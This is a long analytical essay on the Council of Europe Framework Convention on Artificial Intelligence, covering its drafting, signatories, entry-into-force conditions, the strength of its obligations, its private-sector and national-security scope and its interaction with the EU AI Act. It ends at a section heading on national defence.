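# The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as binding international law

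## How the treaty came about and whom it binds so far

The 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (in short, the Convention) is a Council of Europe treaty under which states agree to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with those three values. It is the first treaty on AI written to be legally binding on states. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, and it was not in force. Critics argue that its duties are so loose that, even if it were in force, it would be little stronger than a non-binding declaration.

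The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU member states belong to it. Its name is easily confused with those of two EU institutions, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. The organisation's decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, where each member government has a seat.

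Governments had written a good deal about AI before 2024, but nearly all of it was soft law, meaning principles, codes and declarations that states or companies endorse without taking on a legal duty. Examples include the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. A state that ignores them may face embarrassment but breaks no law. Hard law consists of legally binding rules, which are usually more precise and which a court or other third party can often enforce. But a treaty binds because states consent to it as law, whatever its wording, so it can be hard law in form and still leave so much to each government's discretion that a breach would be difficult to prove.

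A framework convention carries that risk because it sets general duties and leaves the detail to national measures or later agreements. The 1992 UN climate convention, for example, set broad aims, and binding emission targets followed five years later in the Kyoto Protocol. The AI treaty's preamble likewise allows for "further instruments to address specific issues".

### From a finished text to a binding one

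A treaty passes through several stages before it binds anyone. Adoption fixes the wording. By signing, a government shows that it supports the text and may join, but under Article 30 of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), signature alone does not bind it. A signatory must also ratify the treaty, which means obtaining whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then depositing a formal document with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. (The treaty also mentions "acceptance" and "approval", which have the same effect.) Once enough signatories have ratified and a waiting period has passed, the Convention enters into force for those that have ratified it, and they become its Parties. States that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the Convention has entered into force, by invitation and with the agreement of every existing Party.

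Signing does have one legal consequence. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules for treaties, requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, unless entry into force is unduly delayed.

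It is doubtful that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires much of the AI Convention's signatories. In the textbook breach, a state promises to hand something over and destroys it before the treaty takes effect. The AI Convention aims to make activities with AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", and a government that does nothing about AI this year can still begin to comply next year. A signatory therefore need not set up an oversight body, assess risks or report to anyone. It would probably have to do something drastic to violate Article 18.

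### Five years of preparation

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty to May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That September it created an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence for this. The ad hoc committee's Feasibility Study, published in December 2020, compared an ordinary convention, which would set concrete obligations and rights for individuals and companies, to a framework convention of broad principles. It gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed obligations could be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova points out that framework conventions are the exception among Council of Europe treaties.

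A successor body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the text. The Explanatory Report, the drafters' commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, quotes its instructions from the Committee of Ministers: a binding instrument "including notably general common principles". The generality that critics complain of was thus in the mandate before the negotiators wrote a line. (The Explanatory Report helps to interpret the treaty but is not authoritative.)

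All 46 Council of Europe member states took part in negotiating the treaty, along with the EU and eleven other states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The drafters call these eleven "non-European", although the Holy See is in Europe.

The committee met in ten plenary sessions. According to Stoyanova, the public records of these sessions give no insight into the positions of individual states, and the drafting group, which met informally to resolve contentious points, worked in confidence. In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the committee had, at the request of the United States, restricted the drafting group to states that might sign the treaty. Civil society organisations with observer status protested that this excluded them from the drafting. In its commentary the Council of Europe counts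 68 civil society and industry representatives as "participating in the negotiations", which is a fair description of the plenaries but overstates their role in the drafting.

Outsiders could still follow the text through four drafts that the committee published. The first was a "zero draft" in 2022, followed by a revised version that the committee took through a first reading. The chair then prepared the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), which combined provisionally agreed clauses with new proposals, marked with an asterisk, that the committee had not yet discussed. On 18 December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published the outcome of the second reading as the basis for the third and last. The committee approved the final text at its tenth plenary, from 11 to 14 March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it two months later. Stoyanova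 compared the versions and concludes that the concrete level of protection fell during drafting, not least because the final text regulates companies only indirectly.

### Who has signed

The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification in a 23 October 2026 copy of its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The signatories are 15 Council of Europe members, five other states and the EU.

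| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | Montenegro, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania | Uruguay |

Six of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped to negotiate the treaty have not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Among the G7 members, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States signed for themselves, while France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. In a leaflet, the Council of Europe includes "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for those three.

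The Feasibility Study predicted that a loose framework would make states more willing to bind themselves. So far states have been willing to sign, but none ratified in the more than two years covered by the Dutch register. This is only weak evidence against that prediction, since ratification often takes years, and the EU itself took twenty months. The Council of the EU authorised signature in August 2024, and the European Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as recorded in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (European Parliament, 2026). The roll-call breakdown on HowTheyVote.eu shows no dissent among the centre-right, Socialist, liberal and Green members who voted. Two far-right groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations,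 cast 81 of the votes against. The Council of the EU gave final approval on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

The United Kingdom and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France has not signed it. Stoyanova, whose count already includes Uruguay's signature of September 2025, found no ratification by any state. Some web pages are wrong about this. An update dated August 2025 to Werner's 2024 article, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, states that all three countries had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

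### What is missing for entry into force

Under Article 30, the convention can enter into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more ratifications are needed. Three must come from Council of Europe members, and the fourth can come from any signatory, including non-members such as Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

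Once both conditions are met, a three-month period begins, and the Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after it ends. If the last necessary state deposited its document on 12 January 2027, the three months would end on 12 April and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. A deposit on any other day in January would lead to the same date, so the wait is always between three and four months. The same waiting period applies to any party that ratifies later.

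The same calculation shows that a late ratification could not have brought the treaty into force unnoticed. The change log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* shows that new entries have taken up to a month to appear, so the October copy might lack a deposit from late September. But even if all the missing ratifications had arrived then, the treaty would enter into force on 1 January 2027 at the earliest. As of early December 2026, the Convention has no Parties, so it binds nobody, including the EU.

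### Why no EU member state is on the list

France, Germany and the other 25 EU member states are absent because of EU law. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that places duties directly on those who provide and use AI systems, already sets common rules across the Union. The European Commission argued in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)264* (2024), on signing, and again in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), on ratifying, that the Convention covers largely the same ground and should therefore be an "EU only" agreement. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union agreed that "only the Union should become a party to the Convention".

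So the absence of France and Germany from the list is no sign of reluctance. EU law still binds member states to any agreement that the Union concludes. The member states' absence does complicate entry into force, because Article 30 requires ratification by three Council of Europe members, and the 27 EU states cannot supply any of these. That leaves 19 of the 46 members, of which 15 have signed and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The largest economies among the 15 are the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Switzerland and Norway, and several of the others are microstates.

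The Council of the European Union left EU member states a possible way to join the treaty. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body of government representatives that will follow up on the treaty. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose that member states be allowed to join alongside the Union. But the Conference will adopt its rules of procedure only after the Convention enters into force, so this fallback cannot help reach the three Council of Europe member states that must join before then.

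### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, and the signature has remained in place since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The October 2026 copy of the Dutch Treaty Database lists the country as a signatory, with no ratification and no declaration. A government can end its duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention by giving notice that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 for the statute of the International Criminal Court, but the database shows no such notice for the AI treaty. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. American ratification of the AI treaty would matter a great deal politically because the leading AI companies are based there, but it would not count toward the three missing member-state ratifications, since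 the United States is not a member of the Council of Europe.

The United Kingdom signed the convention on the day it opened for signature but had not ratified it by 23 October 2026. The legal hurdle to ratification is modest. In most cases the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which either House can object. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Parts of that agenda overlap with the convention, which Britain helped negotiate. The Compact would have a different reach, however, because the G20 includes China, India and Brazil, none of which took part in the Strasbourg negotiations.

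## What the treaty requires governments to do

Chapters II to VI of the Convention set out what each Party will owe once the treaty is in force. The duties fall on the state, which must pass them down to its ministries, cities and courts through its own rules. For example, a city benefits office might use AI to catch fraud. Software trained on past investigations scores each new claim, and staff investigate the claims with the highest scores, suspending payment while they look. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations, and it counts municipal bodies as public authorities.

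### Which software counts as AI

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions", that can influence physical or virtual environments. The drafters took the definition from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. Stoyanova notes that it aligns with the AI Act's definition. A Party may add detail to the definition in its own law but may not narrow it.

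The definition requires that a system "infers", and the drafters contrast AI with simpler software that follows rules written solely by people. The definition covers the city's fraud score because the software derived its criteria from old cases. It would not cover a program that flagged every claimant with two addresses under a rule written by an official, even if that program stopped just as many payments by mistake. The Council of Europe's July 2023 draft was broader, covering any algorithmic system that used statistical or other mathematical techniques to assist or replace human decision-making.

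### From "shall ensure" to "is called upon"

The duties differ a good deal in strength, which is quickest to judge from the verbs. The treaty does not rank the duties, so the order below follows the ordinary meaning of the words.

| Wording | Articles | What a Party owes |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | 15(1) procedural safeguards | The safeguards must actually be available |
| "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | 4 human rights, 8 transparency and oversight, 9 accountability, 11 privacy, 14(1) remedies | Measures meant to secure the result |
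| "adopt or maintain measures" directed at a goal | 7 dignity and autonomy, 10(1) equality, 16(1) risk management | Measures that work towards the goal |
| measures that "seek to ensure" or "seek to protect" | 5 democracy and the courts, 16(3) dealing with adverse impacts | Measures that attempt it |
| "shall seek to ensure", with "as appropriate" | 15(2) notice that one is dealing with AI, 19 public consultation | An attempt, where the context calls for one |
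| "promote" | 12 reliability, 20 digital skills | Some encouragement |
| "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | 13 safe innovation | Hardly anything that a Party could breach |

The verbs can be a misleading guide to how much each article requires, though. Article 15(1) has the strongest verb, but it applies only where an AI system "significantly impacts" human rights, and the safeguards it requires are those in existing law. Article 14(2), on information and complaints, uses the weaker "adopt or maintain measures" but contains some of the most concrete duties in the treaty.

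Article 4 is the broadest obligation. Each Party must have measures to ensure that activities with AI are consistent with the human rights obligations it already has. The drafters call this an obligation of result, meaning that a Party may choose its methods but answers for the outcome. Stoyanova finds the label confusing. A state does not breach human rights law every time someone comes to harm. Courts ask whether the authorities knew or should have known of the risk, whether they could have prevented it, and whether it was reasonable to expect them to. If the required result is merely that some regulation exists, the label adds little. Stoyanova infers that the drafters were unsure, or could not agree, how demanding the duty should be. (Her objection concerns harm that a state fails to prevent. When a public office itself stops a payment, the question is usually whether it acted lawfully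 and proportionately.)

Article 5 is weaker because it only requires parties to have measures that seek to ensure nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. Parties must also have measures that seek to protect public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The drafters suggest cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and action against disinformation. They add that the article does not change existing standards on free expression, including those for political advertising.

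Chapter III sets out the principles in Articles 7 to 13. The drafters deliberately kept them general, but the commentary makes some more concrete. Respect for human dignity means not reducing people to "mere data points", as careless fraud scoring can. Transparency includes ways of identifying AI-generated content, such as labels and watermarks. Article 13 encourages test environments in which developers can try out systems under a regulator's supervision.

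### What counts as a measure

Most of these articles require Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters chose the phrase so that a Party could rely on laws it already has, and they write that old and new measures may be "equally sufficient". Paragraph 20 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report also allows measures to take the form of guidance, circulars, internal procedures, case law or "non-legally binding measures", as each Party deems appropriate. A government could therefore try to meet a binding duty with a non-binding guideline. The first published draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was stricter because it required each Party to take the necessary measures "in its domestic legislation".

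Despite this flexibility, Article 1(2) requires a government's measures to reflect how severe and how probable the harm is. The drafters expect each Party to start by assessing the risks and to check that its existing law is "sufficient and effective" for AI. Suppose the country in the example has a data protection act and a welfare tribunal, both older than the software. The government could keep them and pass no new law. But if claimants cannot find out why the software flagged them, the old law falls short of Article 14, and the government has to change something. It might only send a circular telling benefits offices to hand over the information, and whether that satisfies the treaty would depend on whether the offices comply.

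### No new human rights, but some new duties

Paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report states that no provision "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". The treaty is meant to apply each Party's existing obligations to AI, and those obligations will differ. The United Kingdom and Norway are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, while Canada, Japan and the United States are not. Article 18, on children and people with disabilities, mentions domestic law partly to accommodate any Party that has not ratified the UN conventions on those subjects. The United States has ratified neither. Governments would probably have found it much harder to agree on a common list of new rights.

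Governments could use the treaty's references to domestic law as an excuse for doing less. The drafters try to rule this out by explaining that such references matter only where domestic law protects people better than international law does, but this explanation is in the commentary, not the articles.

Existing rights can be enough to stop a system. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova cites the case as an example of national courts interpreting the law inventively. But she notes that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on harm from AI systems when she wrote, and she doubts that human rights law can yet supply the detail that the treaty's drafters left out. She expects the treaty to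 have some influence on human rights law in turn, because the European Court often consults other Council of Europe treaties and the AI treaty's principles may help it develop more precise standards.

The treaty adds mostly procedural duties. A Party must provide for documentation, information that lets people contest decisions, a way to complain and repeated risk assessment. It must also consider bans. The drafters refer to "specific new obligations" in paragraph 101. These duties fall on the state, and the treaty gives individuals no rights they could invoke directly.

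### Before the city switches the software on

The most important provision at this stage is Article 16, which requires the state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent, mitigate and document the risks of AI systems. If national rules pass this task to the city, the benefits office has to estimate how often the software will flag honest claimants and what happens to someone without savings who loses a month's income. It must also consider claimants' views and test the software before first use, but both duties apply only "where appropriate".

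The city may not have to do any of this itself. The drafters allow a Party to assess risks at the level of regulation, by sorting AI systems into categories, or to require individual assessments only for certain categories. A country could comply without anyone examining this particular software, provided the government had good reasons for leaving it out.

Article 10 also requires measures aimed at ensuring that activities with AI respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination. If investigators used to concentrate on a few neighbourhoods, the old cases will contain more proven fraud from those places, and the software may keep sending investigators back there. The drafters list unrepresentative training data among the known causes of bias, along with staff's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

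Finally, Article 16(4) requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty itself bans no use of AI. The government decides whether fraud scoring is incompatible with human rights. It has to consider a ban only if it decides that it is, and even then it can choose a milder measure.

### While the software is running

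Risk assessment must continue throughout a system's life, with monitoring and, where appropriate, new tests after significant changes. This should reveal, for example, whether an update has doubled the number of false alarms. Article 11 requires protection for the personal data in the claims. If the system could "significantly affect human rights", Article 14(2)(a) requires the state to ensure that the system and its use are documented and that authorised bodies receive this information.

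The claimant may still never learn that software picked out her claim. Article 15(2) requires Parties to seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI. The drafters think a chatbot on a government website would probably qualify. It is much less clear that someone who fills in a form is "interacting" with software that scores it afterwards. The commentary also exempts situations where notice would defeat the purpose of using the system, giving law enforcement as the example, and a city might argue that this exemption covers fraud checks. Article 14(2)(a) provides for informing affected people, but only "where appropriate and applicable". Stoyanova concludes that the treaty contains no clear and straightforward obligation to tell people that an authority has used an AI system.

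### After a wrong decision

Article 14(1) requires each Party to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, to the extent that its international obligations already require them. Suppose the office suspends an honest claimant's payments for three months. Not every administrative mistake violates a human right, so she would have to show that this one infringed a right such as her right to property or her protection against discrimination.

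Article 14(2) is probably more useful to her. The state must have measures to ensure that she gets enough information about the system to contest the decision and, "where relevant and appropriate", the use of the system itself. She must also have an effective possibility to complain to the competent authorities. To dispute the decision, she needs to know more than that the computer flagged her. The commentary on transparency suggests that she might need a list of the factors the system took into account.

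Article 9 requires measures to ensure accountability, so that the city and the software's supplier cannot simply blame each other. Article 15(1) requires effective procedural guarantees. The convention's explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example, but the article does not mention it.

How much of this the claimant gets depends on how her government interprets a few words in the treaty. One government may hold that a score that helps decide who loses an income obviously has a significant effect on human rights. Another may reply that the score only sorts the queue and that a caseworker makes the decision. On that view, the effect is not significant, and the software does not meet the further condition in Article 14(2)(b) that it "substantially informed" the decision. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report leaves both judgements to each Party, but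 they must be consistent with that Party's human rights law.

In the second country, the claimant keeps any appeal she had before, because Article 21 preserves existing rights. She may also keep a route for complaints, because the wording of the duty to provide one contains no significance test. But she loses the information that would make an appeal worthwhile. Stoyanova objects that the thresholds divide human rights harms into normal and significant ones. Human rights law generally requires a remedy for both, and the severity of the harm affects only how robust the procedure must be.

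### What the 2022 draft would have given the claimant

Under the Council of Europe's Zero Draft, the claimant would have been in a better position. If the software substantially informed a decision affecting her rights, the state had to ensure that she knew this and had a right to human review. The draft also provided for a right of access to records of the software's use and, where appropriate, for explanations in plain language. Before deploying the software, the public authority needed a legal basis and had to consider whether using it was necessary and proportionate. Domestic law governed how people could exercise their rights under the draft. States could restrict those rights to prevent crime or to protect the country's economic well-being, and a government trying to catch benefit fraud might have relied on either ground.

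The Zero Draft also sorted AI systems by risk. States would have had to make providers and users of systems with "significant" risk take preventive measures, and provide for a possible ban on systems with "unacceptable" risk. The draft would have banned a few practices outright, including public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions, and some kinds of social scoring for access to essential services. The ban on social scoring might have covered a version of the fraud software that drew on unrelated data, such as parking fines, but the draft did not define the term.

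According to Stoyanova, the January 2023 revision removed the risk tiers, and the reason can't be documented because the talks were confidential. Most of the individual rights were removed in July 2023, though that text kept a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) still required Parties to put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, ban or other appropriate measure, whereas the final text only requires them to assess the need for such measures. The December draft also had a bracketed article on protecting whistleblowers and another on preserving health and, in brackets, the environment, but neither is an article in the final text.

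Some provisions did get stronger. The July 2023 text only "called upon" Parties to adopt measures against inequality, while in the final version each Party "undertakes" to adopt or maintain them. The route to complain was absent in July, appeared in brackets in December and was included in the treaty. The Zero Draft was also a proposal by the committee's chair that no state had accepted, so it is better evidence of what someone hoped for than of what governments gave up. With those caveats, Stoyanova's finding that protection fell during the drafting seems right, and the loss of human review is what harms the benefit claimant.

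### Are risk tiers necessary?

Stoyanova does not think the treaty is weaker just because it lacks risk tiers. She compares it with the AI Act, which applies many of its duties to "high-risk" systems. The Act lists sensitive areas, but a system used in one of them can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The Act describes four such cases, including software that performs "a narrow procedural task" or only prepares an assessment.

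Stoyanova shows how much this leaves open to argument. Software that helps officials examine asylum claims, for example, can be classified as high-risk only if the risk is traced to the software itself, rather than to the official's final decision, and is shown to be significant. The Act does not settle what standard of causation applies or how to measure significance. The treaty does not require this initial classification, and its general obligations apply to all systems within its scope.

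Stoyanova has a point, but the fraud software is a difficult example for her argument. As she mentions in a footnote, the Act always treats a system in the listed areas as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring claimants for probable fraud is almost certainly profiling. A supplier therefore probably couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by claiming that the score only prepares the caseworker's assessment. The Act would then put specific duties on the supplier and the city, whereas the treaty would leave the government to decide what to require of them. The Act also prohibits some practices, which Stoyanova sets aside, while the treaty prohibits none. She acknowledges that the word "significantly" in Articles 14 and 15 brings back much of the uncertainty that the treaty avoids by having no tiers. Her comparison shows that tiers can create loopholes, but not that the treaty protects people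 as well as the Act does.

### HUDERIA, the optional method

Article 16 lists what risk assessments must take into account but does not specify how to carry them out. The Zero Draft would have required Parties to base their methods on a model in an appendix, which then contained only the words "Under development". The civil liberties group Statewatch posted a draft methodology, along with comments from several member states, in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The final treaty has no such appendix. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the drafting committee planned to continue working on a methodology after the treaty's adoption.

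The result is HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee adopted the four-part method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. The benefits office would begin with a context-based risk analysis, recording what the software is for, what data it uses and whom it could harm, to decide how thorough the rest of the assessment should be. It would then consult the people affected, such as claimants, caseworkers and welfare advisers. In the impact assessment, it would judge how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether it is reversible and how probable it is. Finally, the office would write a mitigation plan, which might, for example, continue payments to claimants until a caseworker has confirmed the suspicion. It should repeat the exercise as the software or its use changes.

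The committee also planned a companion, the HUDERIA Model, with practical tools and more detailed recommendations. Parties may use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method without breaching the Convention, provided that their approach meets the requirements of Article 16.

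## What the treaty leaves out or leaves to each state

Article 3 applies the duties in Chapters II to VI to activities at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement, if they have "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". It sets different rules for public authorities, companies, security services, researchers and armed forces. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) describes the scope as the most disputed question of the negotiations. States cannot add their own exclusions by reservation, because the only reservation the treaty allows concerns federal states.

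| Example | What Article 3 means for it |
|---|---|
| Police use face recognition to find a robbery suspect | The Party must apply the whole treaty |
| A company screens job applicants with AI | The Party must address the risks, but chooses whether to apply Chapters II to VI |
| An intelligence service sifts intercepted messages with AI | The Party may leave the treaty aside |
| An army selects targets with AI | The treaty does not apply |
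| A lab uses a powerful model only internally | Uncertain, and it depends on what the staff use the model for |

### Public authorities and their contractors

Under Article 3(1)(a), a Party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines a public authority as any public-law body, from supranational to municipal, and any private person who exercises official powers. It also counts companies that work under a contract with an authority or provide public services for it. The treaty would therefore still apply if the city in the earlier example paid a company to run its fraud scoring. The full treaty also applies to hiring software if a ministry uses it to select civil servants or pays a recruitment agency to do so.

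### All other companies

For the rest of the private sector, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. The Party can either apply Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must announce its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies.

The treaty requires governments to address AI risks in the private sector. Babická and Giacomin write in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that it does not cover private actors by default, but this is true only of its detailed duties. A government that declines to apply those duties to private actors must still do something about a company's hiring tool that rejects women more often than equally qualified men. According to the Explanatory Report, merely acknowledging the risk is not enough.

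But a Party may not have to do much. Under paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report, it does not necessarily need new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". Paragraph 20 mentions industry agreements that facilitate self-regulation. Babická and Giacomin, who work for the International Commission of Jurists, object that neither the treaty nor the commentary explains what the other measures can be. This is a little unfair, since the commentary names some kinds, but it sets no minimum, so there is no way to tell from it whether a code of conduct that half of all employers ignore would be enough.

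The state's choice could decide whether a rejected job applicant can challenge the result. If her country applies the chapters to companies, Article 14 on information and complaints covers her as it does the benefits claimant. If it has chosen other measures, she depends on those measures and on existing law. Under Article 3, a Party may not use this choice to limit its international human rights obligations.

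### How the negotiators arrived at a choice

The December 2023 draft still offered three options on private-sector coverage. Option A covered public and private actors. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and required only "appropriate steps" for private entities. Option C covered both sectors in principle but let Parties address private-sector risks "progressively". Shortly before the last plenary, negotiators added opt-out versions, under which the treaty would have covered a Party's companies unless the Party declared otherwise.

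Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A, but she could have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions because full coverage would have remained the default. Instead, the drafting group settled on the present "à la carte" system at the very end, and she reports that the plenary did not meaningfully discuss it. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to exclude the private sector.

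### Three declarations and eighteen silences

The Dutch Treaty Database contains three declarations on the private sector. On signing, Norway declared that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" of Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification. Ukraine, also on signing, chose "other appropriate measures". Its declaration largely repeats the treaty and names no law, regulator or code, so companies and citizens in Ukraine learn little from it. The declaration is probably still enough to satisfy Article 3, which requires a Party to say how it will meet its obligation but presents the answer as a choice between two options.

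The EU's declaration, made on ratification, falls between these two. The EU promises to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that market, make available or use AI systems in the Union, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act. It adds that other EU law may contribute. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) says the AI Act and other relevant EU law should be the exclusive means of carrying out the treaty in the Union.

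The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and Switzerland, had made no declaration by 23 October 2026. None of them is late, because a state can wait until it ratifies. But the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, has not said which duties, if any, it would place on them under the treaty.

### What the AI Act's delay does to the EU's promise

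Less than two months after ratifying, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, the part of the Act that matters most for the EU's declaration. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as toys.

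One reason was that technical standards were late. Companies that follow the official European standards can presume that they comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard and were still working on the rest. The Omnibus also cites delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking systems.

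The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market or in service when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside those rules for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Act contained this exemption from the start, but the delay gives suppliers of recruitment software another 16 months to benefit from it.

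The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's content. Companies must now support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it, and fewer systems count as safety components of products. But the EU also added bans on AI systems for producing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", which would mean that the EU has mostly delayed its promise rather than weakened it.

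The Convention is not yet in force, so the EU is not in breach of it. But if the four missing ratifications came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, eight months before the AI Act's high-risk rules for recruitment apply. During those months, the EU would have to rely on its data protection and non-discrimination laws and on the parts of the AI Act that already apply. That might be enough, because the treaty leaves its parties so much freedom in choosing measures.

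The wording of the declaration also limits how far the EU can lower its standards. In it, the EU promises to apply the chapters and names the AI Act as the means. If the Act turned out not to meet the chapters' requirements, or if the EU weakened it further, other Parties could argue that the EU was still obliged to apply the chapters in full.

### National security

Article 3(2) states that a Party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. A government may therefore choose whether to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. The exclusion covers these activities regardless of who carries them out, so it extends to a company that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service.

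The article adds "the understanding" that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The Explanatory Report lists the usual tests for surveillance that interferes with human rights. The surveillance must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where the state's obligations require it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

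The treaty still covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. When police use face recognition to find a robbery suspect, the Party must assess the risks and provide the safeguards described earlier. If they use the same cameras to look for a foreign spy, the government can invoke the exclusion for that search only. Terrorism cases will be harder to classify. Article 3 does not specify who decides where national security begins, so each government will at first decide for itself.

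The exclusion became broader in some respects during the last months of drafting. Most of the versions in the December 2023 draft applied only to "essential" national security interests, and one required the activities to be "necessary" to protect them. The final text requires only that activities be "related to" the protection of national security interests. Several versions also exempted activities only "if" they complied with international law, so a government that broke human rights law would arguably have lost the exemption. It is doubtful that the final text, which refers to an "understanding" that the activities comply, has the same effect. The negotiators did reject a worse wording, which would have preserved any measures that a Party "determines are necessary".

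National security is the sole responsibility of each EU member state, and the Commission proposed to take no position on it in the Conference of the Parties. But the member states are not Parties. If France wanted to place its intelligence services under the treaty, it would have no obvious way to do so, though it could adopt the same safeguards in French law.

### National defence

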